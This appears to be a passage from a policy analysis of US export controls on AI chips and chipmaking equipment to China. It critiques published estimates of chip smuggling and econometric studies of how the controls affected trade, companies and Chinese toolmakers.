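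Suppose a Chinese chip with a TPP of 5,000 qualifies. The ceiling is then 5,500, which allows the H20 (2,368) and excludes the H200 (about 15,800). But the draft also lists memory speed as a measure. If the Chinese chip's memory speed is 2 terabytes per second, the limit is 2.2 terabytes per second, and the H20 exceeds it at 4.0. Whether Nvidia could sell the H20 would depend on whether a chip had to pass every test.

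Commerce would also limit quantity by presuming denial of any sale that would take the restricted countries' total computing power above 5% of America's. If the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents, the limit would be 500,000. Chips already in China and chips rented abroad would count toward the limit, so China might be over it before the first sale.

The act's weak point is its reliance on estimates of Chinese production. Commerce could lower the ceiling on a chip's performance from one year to the next only if it told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it, so one overestimate could be hard to undo. The draft excludes Chinese-designed chips made in foreign factories, but the Huawei chips made by TSMC show how easily analysts can miscount those.

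The results of the random checks could instead trigger a tighter rule. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that BIS decides it can tolerate 2% of exported servers going missing but not 5%. Every year it picks 300 servers at random, each from a different site, and tells the owners to send in a chip from each one. It commits in advance to requiring location checks on all new exports if 11 or more owners can't send in the chip.

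| Missing owners needed to trigger action | Chance of action if 2% are really missing | Chance of action if 5% are really missing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 98% |
| 11 | 4% | 89% |

A trigger of eight would catch almost every serious problem but would also lead to unnecessary checks in about one year in four. BIS might still prefer it if location checks turn out to be cheap.

Officials could plan to repeal a control once Chinese factories have met at least half of domestic demand with chips as good as the controlled ones for two years in a row. At that point American companies would still be losing sales, but the control would be denying China much less. But if the goal is to keep the largest possible lead, even the remaining half may be worth denying, so officials can't choose this threshold until they have chosen the goal.

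No trigger can force an administration to act during trade talks, as the unpublished Entity List additions show. Congress could make the agreed response automatic unless the commerce secretary publishes a reason to stop it. Tightening should take effect the day BIS announces the result, because buyers who see the count approaching 11 will otherwise stock up.

### How much to publish

Outsiders can check an evaluation only if they can see the evidence, and much of the evidence is secret. License files list companies' customers and prices. Intelligence reports can reveal how an agency got its information. If BIS published the results of random checks by country, smugglers could see which routes inspectors were missing.

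The usual solution is to publish totals without company names. That works poorly for AI chips because Nvidia sells so many of them that a competitor could closely estimate its sales from a monthly total. Publishing the figures six months late, or as ranges, would protect Nvidia better and still let researchers follow the trend.

The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act would require a public report, with a classified annex if the State Department wants one. The SCALE Act would also have the government publish its measures of Chinese computing power, with sensitive details in an annex. Evidence about the Chinese military is the most likely to be in these annexes, so the public would have the least information about one of the main reasons for the controls.

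GAO could reduce this problem because its auditors can hold security clearances. They could read the annex and state publicly whether it supports the published conclusions, and how confident readers should be in them, without revealing sources or customers. Senators have already asked GAO to study the effectiveness of the October 2022 rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

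## Estimating how many chips get through

To judge whether the controls limit China's access to chips, an evaluator needs to know how many controlled chips reach China each year. Nobody records that number, because smugglers don't name China on their export declarations and BIS can count only the diversions it discovers. Analysts therefore have to estimate the total from known cases.

In the most detailed public study, from April 2026, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. It sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 290,000 and a 5% chance that it is above 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

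Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The diversion method starts with alleged cases outside China and scales them up to account for cases nobody has found. The resale method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods should give about the same total, because every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold.

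### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI lists 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of that. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may have left the supply chain without reaching China. The study therefore assumes that 50% to 100% of the Super Micro servers reached China, along with 0% to 100% of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed. A rough calculation can use the midpoints of those ranges.

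| Case | Alleged H100-equivalents | Share assumed to reach China | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 75% | 105,750 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,500 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,250 |

Epoch AI also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall, which lowers the total to 153,000. Finally, it divides this total by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that authorities or journalists ever notice. If they notice one chip in four, the true total is four times what they have found.

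| Detection rate | Total without discounts | Total with discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 80% | 352,500 | 191,250 |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimate by eight, while the discounts reduce it by less than half. Most of the uncertainty in the diversion route therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for AI chips.

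Epoch AI's middle value of 25% draws on studies of other hidden offenses, which put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling resembles these more than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through old invoices and find earlier shipments. That reasoning fits large schemes that run for months better than it fits a trader who carries 20 chips across the border from Hong Kong and keeps no invoices. Tax inspectors can also audit anyone in their own country, whereas BIS can hardly investigate inside China.

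The study's main text puts detection between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, but a footnote puts it between 10% and 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The model may use the footnote's numbers, because the median is about 2.45 times the minimum and the maximum is about 2.45 times the median. With a maximum of 60% instead of 80%, the discounted total would be 255,000 instead of 191,250. The choice affects only the low end of the estimate, because both ranges start at 10%.

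Diversions also take time to become public. BIS put a hold on shipments to the intermediary in the Super Micro case long before prosecutors made the allegations public. A study published in April 2026 could therefore have missed many diversions from late 2025 that investigators already knew about.

### From sellers to a total

The resale route builds on a model in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Reporters had found about 70 distributors advertising banned Nvidia chips in China in mid-2024. Some of these might have had no chips to sell, and other distributors might not have advertised, so Grunewald and Fist allowed for between 38 and 150 distributors. They assumed each sold between 17 chips a month, at the low end of press reports,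 and 1,000.

Estimates range from 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each seller. For a range this wide, the best midpoint is the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends), which is about 1,565 chips a year. The same method gives about 75 sellers, who together would have sold around 117,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, so dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000 smuggled chips.

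This calculation treats every seller as typical, but a few sell far more than the rest. If sales are skewed the way company sizes commonly are, the average seller sells about 2,700 chips a year, while the typical one sells 1,565. Seventy-five sellers would then sell about 200,000 chips a year. A reporter who interviews 11 sellers could easily miss the two or three who handle much of the trade.

Epoch AI widened its estimate for 2025 to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reporters were counting them. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government had blocked exports of the H20. The Financial Times reported that one company sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

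Grunewald and Fist checked their work against online shops, where they found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a chip listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives a total of about 98,000 chips. The total is uncertain because few sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and several brokers may have been advertising the same servers.

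### Monte Carlo simulation

An analyst who is unsure of the inputs can run a Monte Carlo simulation. The program picks a random value for each input from the range the analyst considers plausible, calculates the result and stores it, then repeats the process many times with new random values.

In one round for the diversion route, the program might pick 60% for Super Micro, 20% for Megaspeed, 85% for the accuracy of reports and 15% for detection, which gives 775,000 H100-equivalents. In the next, it might pick 90%, 70%, 75% and 45%, which gives 391,000. After many thousands of rounds, the program sorts the answers. The middle answer is the median, and removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves the 90% interval.

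The simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs carries through to the estimate, but it can't make the inputs more accurate. If the real detection rate is 5%, running the simulation a million times with rates between 10% and 80% won't reveal that.

Epoch AI's simulation of the diversion route has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The hand calculation matches the ends of that interval well, but its middle value is higher, at 612,000. One reason is that the hand calculation's midpoints are guesses, since the study gives ranges without fully explaining how likely each value within them is. Assuming a detection rate of 29% instead of 25% would close the gap.

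The other reason is that putting the median of each input into a formula doesn't generally produce the median of the answer, which would be true even if every input matched. For example, Epoch AI's medians for 2024 and 2025 add up to 639,000, but its median for the two years together is 663,000.

The error is much larger for averages. An official who averages the experts' detection rates before dividing will underestimate the expected amount of smuggling, because a low detection rate raises the total far more than a high one reduces it. Suppose detection rates of 10%, 25% and 80% are equally likely. The three discounted totals in the table average 778,000, but dividing 153,000 by the average rate, 38%, gives only about 400,000.

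### Blending the two routes

The resale route gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two routes by repeatedly drawing a random result from each and taking a weighted average. It gave more weight to the diversion route, which is based partly on quantities stated in indictments.

The combined median of 660,000 is much closer to the resale figure because the results of both routes have a long tail of very high values. Suppose each route could produce only 200,000, 600,000 or 1.6 million, all equally likely. The nine possible pairs have averages of 200,000, 400,000 (twice), 600,000, 900,000 (twice), 1.1 million (twice) and 1.6 million. The median of these averages is 900,000, although the median of each route is 600,000. The chance of getting the highest value also falls from one in three to one in nine.

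Averaging therefore both raises the median and narrows the interval. The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two routes are unrelated, so that an overestimate in one tends to offset an underestimate in the other. But the routes share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's table of resale cases, and some of the servers that the Financial Times saw for sale may have been the ones in the Super Micro indictment. Picking one route at random in each round, instead of averaging both, would have given an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million. That wider range probably better reflects what was known.

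### Chips and H100-equivalents

The gap between the main public estimates depends on whether they count chips or computing power. By the usual measure, an older A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, and a newer B200 has about two and a half times that of an H100. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
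|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, and its estimate of their computing power is 54% higher. Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips were the newest Blackwell models, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed.

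Adding chip counts to H100-equivalents causes errors. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by adding its own 312,000 for 2025 to the 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist give for 2024. But the 2024 figure is a count of chips, which Epoch AI calculates were worth only about 103,000 H100s because many were A100s. With Epoch AI's figure, the total would be about 415,000.

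Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024 is especially wide because they included another smuggling method, in which a real cloud company abroad serves as a front. They thought there might be one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them to China. They estimated only a 20% chance that this happened on a large scale in 2024. The allegations about Megaspeed, which mostly concern later purchases, closely match this method.

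These analysts had also greatly underestimated smuggling before. In October 2023, their median estimate was that smugglers would take 12,500 chips to China in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was 11 times as high.

### New allegations since April 2026

The evidence for Epoch AI's second-largest case has weakened, though the case may also be much bigger than estimated. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia hasn't said how many it found there. If all the chips are accounted for, the hand calculation falls from 612,000 to 434,000.

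The same article relays a report by The Information that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies. The report, citing two people who know her, says the companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, about 50% more than the 157,000 in all 12 of Epoch AI's cases. Nobody has proved the allegation in court, and Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It is also unclear how many of the 240,000 chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases.

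Adding these chips to the list and dividing by 25% again would be a mistake, because it would treat each newly discovered chip as evidence of three more that nobody has found. If the allegation is true, much of this smuggling may already be in Epoch AI's estimate as undetected chips, in which case the discovery has raised the detection rate. If a model keeps that rate fixed, its estimate rises whenever prosecutors uncover more smuggling. ChinaTalk had a similar problem when the Super Micro case became public. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000, although the number of chips in China hadn't changed.

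### Nvidia's view of the scale

In October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, said it had found 32 banned Nvidia B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, though it couldn't tell where they physically were. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of any AI chip smuggling. On December 1, 2026, he told House investigators that he had seen reports of it and did not deny it, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026). That headline goes too far, since seeing reports of smuggling is different from admitting that Nvidia did it. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that a leading House Republican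 said Huang had "recanted".

Part of the dispute is about what to compare the smuggled chips with, so Nvidia could be right about its sales and its critics right about the effect on China. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which is a small share of Nvidia's business but a far larger share of China's AI computing power.

US officials have said little about the national total. Their public statements about the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases don't indicate how much smuggling they think they have missed.

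### Measuring the detection rate

Biologists have a way of counting animals they can't see, called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. The share of marked fish in the new catch shows what share of the whole population they marked. The same reasoning works with two lists of smuggling cases:

total cases = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

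Suppose prosecutors know of 40 cases, reporters know of 30, and 12 are on both lists. Reporters have found 12 of the prosecutors' 40 cases, or 30%. If they have also found 30% of all cases, then their 30 cases imply a total of 100. The two lists together contain 58 different cases, so 42 are still unknown and the detection rate is 58%. With so few cases, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 65 to 130 due to chance alone.

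The formula works only if being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Suppose six of the 12 shared cases are on the reporters' list only because they read the indictments. Without those six, the reporters have 24 cases, of which six are shared, and the estimate rises to 160. Big, careless schemes also tend to attract both prosecutors and reporters, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is too high if reporters avoid cases that prosecutors have already brought, or if the two groups look in different countries.

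Epoch AI's tables show how far off this estimate can be. The diversion table has 12 cases, the resale table has six separate entries with quantities, and five appear in both. The formula gives 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 cases in total. The tables already contain 13, so investigators would have missed only one, which isn't credible. The five cases are in both tables because a single news story described both how the chips left the supply chain and who bought them.

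Cases also range from six chips to 80,000, so even an accurate count of cases might be of little use for estimating the number of chips. Analysts could do the calculation separately for large and small cases, but there are hardly any large ones to count.

Serial numbers would give a more direct estimate of the detection rate. Suppose American investigators obtained the serial numbers of 200 banned chips for sale in China, each from a different seller, and looked them up in Nvidia's records. If 50 came from shipments already under suspicion, the detection rate would be about 25%, with a 95% range of roughly 19% to 31%. With the earlier discounts, that would narrow the diversion estimate to between about 490,000 and 800,000. Buying the chips outright at $30,000 each would cost $6 million, or less than 3% of BIS's 2026 budget.

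Anyone who collects serial numbers inside China risks arrest, and sellers can remove or alter them. A sample of chips offered for sale would also miss those that a large company smuggles for its own use. Even so, BIS would probably learn more about the scale of smuggling from 200 reliable serial numbers than from another simulation.

### What gray-market prices can reveal

Analysts can also compare the prices of smuggled and legal chips. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks. In mid-2025, a distributor compared the market to a seafood market and told the Financial Times, "There's no shortage" (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*).

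The prices Epoch AI collected vary more than this suggests. One broker charged $230 million for 4,800 chips that would have cost about $180 million from the manufacturer, a 28% premium. In another sale, around 2,000 chips sold for $103 million, about double the manufacturer's price.

The premium on smuggled chips puts an upper limit on the share that smugglers lose. If officials seized one shipment in five, smugglers who pay the normal price would have to charge 25% more for the other four to cover the loss. At a premium of 28%, they can't be losing more than about 22% of their chips, and the real figure must be lower because the premium also has to cover other costs and profit. Low premiums are therefore good evidence that officials rarely stop a shipment.

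A low price premium on smuggled chips is weak evidence that many are getting through. The premium could fall because smugglers are bringing in more chips, or because buyers have found an alternative, such as renting chips in Malaysia or buying H20s. Analysts can partly separate these explanations by tracking the number of listings as well as prices. If prices fall while listings rise, supply has probably grown. If both fall, demand has probably dropped. BIS could collect these figures every week from public websites, although the largest deals never appear there.

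### Comparing production with known data centers

Analysts can avoid relying on the detection rate by counting how many chips Nvidia ships and subtracting those they can locate in data centers outside China. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, does this with a commercial model of each AI chip's production and destination. The firm says in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

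Converting gigawatts to a number of chips depends on how much power each chip uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt each. If each chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, the number falls to 750,000. With an even mix of H100s and B200s, that would still be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch AI's median. Some of the difference may be chips that arrived in 2026, after Epoch AI's estimate ends. Outsiders can't easily check the rest because SemiAnalysis sells access to the model.

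The method's main weakness is that it subtracts one very large number from another. Suppose Nvidia ships 10 million chips and analysts find 9.4 million outside China, which leaves 600,000. If their count is off by 4%, the remainder could be anywhere from 224,000 to 976,000. The method also counts any chip the analysts fail to locate as smuggled.

The subtraction works better in a small country, where a large surplus is hard to explain. Grunewald reports that the servers a Bangkok company allegedly received in the Super Micro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

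Trade statistics allow a similar comparison. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. For 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that about $11 billion or more of suspicious trade is visible in public data.

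The estimated number of chips depends on the price assumed for each one. The Super Micro allegations imply about $31,000 a chip. Nanos and colleagues calculate an average value of about $400,000 for servers from Malaysia and Indonesia, which implies about $50,000 a chip if each server holds eight.

| Trade gap | Chips at $50,000 each | Chips at $31,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $3.2 billion (Malaysia, 2024–25) | 64,000 | 103,000 |
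| $11 billion (2026) | 220,000 | 355,000 |

Gaps like these can arise without any smuggling. China records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it sent them. If a server is built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong, China can record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the 2026 trade may also be legal. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered China since Washington began allowing their sale there in December 2025. At $50,000 each, they would be worth $2 billion.

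Analysts can't use average prices to tell licensed H200s from smuggled ones, just as they couldn't use them to tell H20s from H100s. BIS can distinguish licensed H200s from smuggled ones because it knows which licenses it has issued and because exporters have to test samples from every H200 shipment. If BIS subtracted licensed deliveries from China's import figures each month and published the difference as a range, outside analysts could check their estimates against it without seeing any company's sales.

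## Estimating effects on trade, companies and chipmaking

Import figures can show roughly how many chips reached China, but not how many would have arrived without the controls. Chip sales also rise and fall with the economy, new products and government subsidies. Economists try to remove those influences by comparing trade that a rule restricts with similar trade that it doesn't.

### Difference-in-differences

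The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group the rule affects:

effect = (restricted after − restricted before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The table gives invented figures for American chip exports before and after a rule on sales to China.

| Exports, $ million a month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
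| Controlled chips to China | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Controlled chips to other countries | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Other chips to China | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Other chips to other countries | 100 | 95 | −5 |

Exports of controlled chips to China fell by $40 million, but sales of the same chips elsewhere also fell by $10 million, so the estimated effect is −$30 million. This assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which economists call parallel trends. The bottom two rows cast doubt on that assumption. Uncontrolled chips also did worse in China than elsewhere, by $15 million, perhaps because Chinese phone makers were having a bad year. Removing that difference as well gives an estimate of −$15 million, which is called a triple difference.

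Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the rule. If they did, that is reassuring, but it can't prove that they would have continued to do so without the rule.

Most studies use the logarithm of trade flows to compare large and small flows in percentages. A coefficient b means a proportional change of eᵇ − 1, so a coefficient of −0.243 means a fall of 21.6%.

### What goes wrong with chips

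Buying ahead of a rule inflates the "before" figure, as in the earlier example of imports before a ban. Here, if early orders were $130 million a month instead of $100 million, the simple estimate would double to −$60 million. Buyers who expect another rule can also raise the "after" figure, and an increase from $60 million to $90 million would bring the original estimate to zero. Researchers can leave out the months just before a rule, but that doesn't help much here because Chinese buyers have nearly always had another rule to expect. American officials have said since 2022 that they would update the controls every year, according to CSIS's study of chipmaking equipment.

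The more chips are smuggled to China through comparison countries, the more effective the rule appears, because smuggling raises exports to those countries. Suppose $20 million of controlled chips a month now reaches China through Malaysia. Exports to other countries rise to $110 million, and the estimate becomes −$50 million. But China is getting $80 million worth, so the rule has cut its supply by only $10 million.

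Broad customs codes group controlled chips with other chips, so a fall in exports under a code doesn't show which chips were stopped. If controlled chips make up a fifth of the exports under a code, a rule that stops all of them cuts those exports by 20%, but so does a rule that stops a fifth of every kind of chip. The Census Bureau working paper *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026) avoids this problem by using export records that include each product's control classification. It found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. Foreign customs data rarely include comparable classifications.

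China's industrial policy is the hardest influence to separate from the effects of export controls. China published targets for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment in September 2015, three years before the modern controls began. If subsidies raise demand for the same machines that the United States later restricts, no comparison with other products or countries will fully correct for that demand.

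### American chips, European and Japanese machines

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) applies the triple difference to monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024. The working paper, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the United States, the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. It tracks exports under 32 customs codes for chips, wafers and equipment through four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023.

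| Exports to China | Estimated change after controls |
|---|---|
| American chips | −21.6% |
| American equipment | No clear change |
| Chips from the other six exporters | No clear change |
| Equipment from the other six exporters | +66.2% |
| Equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Equipment from Singapore | +94% |
| Equipment from Japan | +65% |
| Equipment from Taiwan | −38% |

The fall in American chip exports is quite uncertain, with a 95% range from about −39% to zero. It is also a poor measure of the effect on AI chips, since most of them ship from Asia. The 26% fall in Taiwan's chip exports to China probably better reflects the trade BIS wanted to stop, although the customs codes also cover many ordinary chips.

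Equipment exports from outside the United States rose by about $11.45 billion a year, which Bonnet and colleagues interpret as an unintended effect of controls that Washington imposed alone. Their estimate of a 66% increase is probably too high. It fell to 37% when they allowed for changes in China's demand for broader groups of products, which suggests that part of the increase came from a general building boom in China.

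The rise became clear around June 2023, about eight months after the October 2022 controls and shortly before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. Chinese factories may have been rushing to buy machines before those new rules began as much as they were replacing American ones.

Some of the replacements may have come from American companies' factories abroad. CSIS compared what the three largest US toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) sold in China with all US exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Their sales were 1.6 times exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, so in 2024 at most a third of what they sold in China was shipped from the United States. KLA and Applied Materials have been expanding their factories in Singapore. A machine that KLA ships from there to China counts as a Singaporean export, so the study would treat it as a foreign substitute for an American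 product.

Bonnet and colleagues also looked for rerouting. Equipment exports from the non-American suppliers to Southeast Asia rose too, and treating those countries separately raised the estimate for China from 66% to 73%. The machines may have gone on to China, or Southeast Asian factories may have bought more of them.

### Korean memory

Finer customs codes should help. In *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, Kim and Cho (2024) matched Korea's ten-digit codes to American export control numbers and compared monthly exports from January 2018 to March 2024. After October 2022, exports of controlled chip products to China and Hong Kong fell by 13.7%, and exports of memory chips by 31.9%. The number of memory chips exported barely changed, but their average price fell by 34.6%. Kim and Cho conclude that Korean companies switched to selling China less advanced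 memory.

They then repeated the analysis without the control numbers. The fall in memory exports shrank to about 25%, which is consistent with uncontrolled goods diluting the result, but the fall for all chips grew slightly, to 15%. Adding the control numbers made little difference overall because 92% of Korea's chip exports to China fell under a controlled category.

The study's main weakness is that Kim and Cho found no Korean customs code matching entry 3A090, the entry for AI chips. BIS also didn't control high-bandwidth memory until December 2024, so it's unclear how the October 2022 rule would have caused the drop in memory. If Chinese buyers had lost interest in expensive memory for some other reason, the figures would look much the same.

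Bonnet and colleagues found no fall in Korean chip exports, but their range for Korea runs from about −21% to +74%, which includes Kim and Cho's estimate of −13.7%. That range is too wide for the European study to confirm or refute the Korean one.

### What the controls cost American companies

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed staff report, studies American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists. It compares these suppliers with similarly sized exporters to China in the same industry whose customers BIS had not listed or had not yet listed. Because BIS lists companies at different times, the report makes a separate comparison for each round of listings and combines the results. Otherwise, a supplier that lost its customer in 2019 might have served as the "unaffected" comparison for one that lost its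 customer in 2020.

Stock prices of the affected suppliers fell by 2.5% more than normal market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million in market value for each of 156 suppliers, or about $130 billion in total. The suppliers also cut off Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, ending 50% to 75% more of those relationships than comparable companies did. Three years later, they had not made up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

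The $130 billion reflects losses investors expected from the listings, not losses the companies had already taken. The stock data end in 2022, so most of the listings came before the country-wide chip rules. The main sample for the revenue and jobs results excludes 17 cases in which the supplier's stock reacted more to a later listing than to the first. This tilts the sample toward companies that the first listing clearly hurt, but the results are similar, though less precise, when the 17 are included.

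CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It sorts 30 leading chip companies by whether their executives told investors that the controls affected them. Companies that reported an effect spent 68% more on research and development in the two years after October 2022 than in the two years before, compared with a 27% increase at the other companies.

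As a difference-in-differences estimate, this would mean the controls raised research spending by 41 percentage points, which is hard to believe. BIS restricted the companies making chips and tools for AI, and AI was booming, so the parallel trends assumption fails badly. CSIS more or less acknowledges this by listing the AI boom first among its possible explanations. The sample also includes only companies that were in a stock index in September 2024, which leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out by then.

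The study has patent results only for the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, after which filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the rest. According to its introduction, filings also rose more at companies affected in 2022, but the study has no data on this because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after filing.

A company can lose Chinese sales and still increase its research budget because its other customers are buying more. Measuring the effect of export controls therefore requires estimating how much more it would have spent if it had kept the Chinese sales as well. ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut their research spending by 24% (ITIF, 2025). No government has ordered a complete break, so this is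 closer to a worst case than an estimate of what existing controls cost. In ITIF's model, Chinese companies pick up only $9 billion of the lost sales, while about $62 billion goes to South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan.

### Patents and the flow of knowledge

Patents can also show whether ideas still cross the border. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, counted patent applications in 39,076 technical fields from 2015 to 2020. American applications in China fell by only about 5% overall after January 2018. But when the researchers used machine learning to sort the fields into three groups by how they had changed, they found a steep drop in 4,633, or 12% of the fields. They take this as evidence that American policy really was a "small yard, high fence".

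This reasoning is close to circular. Anyone who sorts thousands of fields by how much they changed will find a group that fell, even if the changes were random and policy had no effect. The same sorting also produced a group of fields where applications rose by a comparable amount. Comparing the falling fields with applications from other countries doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers had already chosen those fields because their American applications fell. The estimated fall ranges from 12% to 90%, depending on the statistical model.

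Yang and colleagues also overstate the size of the drop. They report 66% because they read a logarithmic coefficient of −0.662 directly as a percentage. The correct conversion gives about 48%, and even that is rough because the typical field had less than one American application a month. The event they studied was the start of American tariffs on washing machines and solar panels, so their result is weak evidence about chip controls that came more than four years later.

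### Who equips China's chip factories

Chipmaking equipment is the best place to study whether controls help or hurt Chinese industry, because several companies sell each kind of tool and publish their sales. Chinese imports of equipment nearly doubled in December 2023 from a year earlier. The three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and the leading Japanese companies also did better in China than elsewhere.

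CSIS thinks buying ahead is the most likely explanation. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM said that Chinese customers were still working through earlier purchases and would probably buy less soon. Many machines were apparently uninstalled. A Lam Research executive also described stockpiling. Strong sales in those years are therefore poor evidence that the controls did not harm foreign toolmakers, because some of the revenue came from purchases that would otherwise have been made later.

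Chinese toolmakers were growing quickly from a low base. In 2023 they supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6% of what factories in China bought, or 15% according to the research firm Bernstein. Nearly all the equipment they supplied was for older kinds of chip. The 2015 plan had called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for one older generation of chips before 2020 and 30% for a more advanced one before 2025. Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but possibly miss those for equipment.

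CSIS's study treats these figures as evidence that the controls were not to blame. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls had set off the boom, growth should have sped up. The study also mentions another explanation for the slowdown. Factories that were stockpiling foreign machines needed fewer Chinese ones, so a boost to domestic toolmakers might not appear until the stockpile ran out. The figures also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which don't publish accounts and may be among the most important toolmakers.

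Industry critics say the same growth reflects customers that Chinese suppliers gained because of American policy. René Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, has warned that controls force rival ecosystems to develop. CSIS has published differing views. Another of its papers, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, argues that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent and unified Chinese effort, and cites the growing market share of local toolmakers.

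### The case that controls speed up substitution

A new toolmaker needs customers more than money. Its early machines break down and produce more faulty chips, and it learns to fix them by working with a factory that uses them every day. A factory that can buy from Applied Materials has little reason to put up with this. Once it can't, or fears it soon won't be able to, it has good reason to help a local supplier. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, the memory chipmaker YMTC put more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to work on removing American technology.

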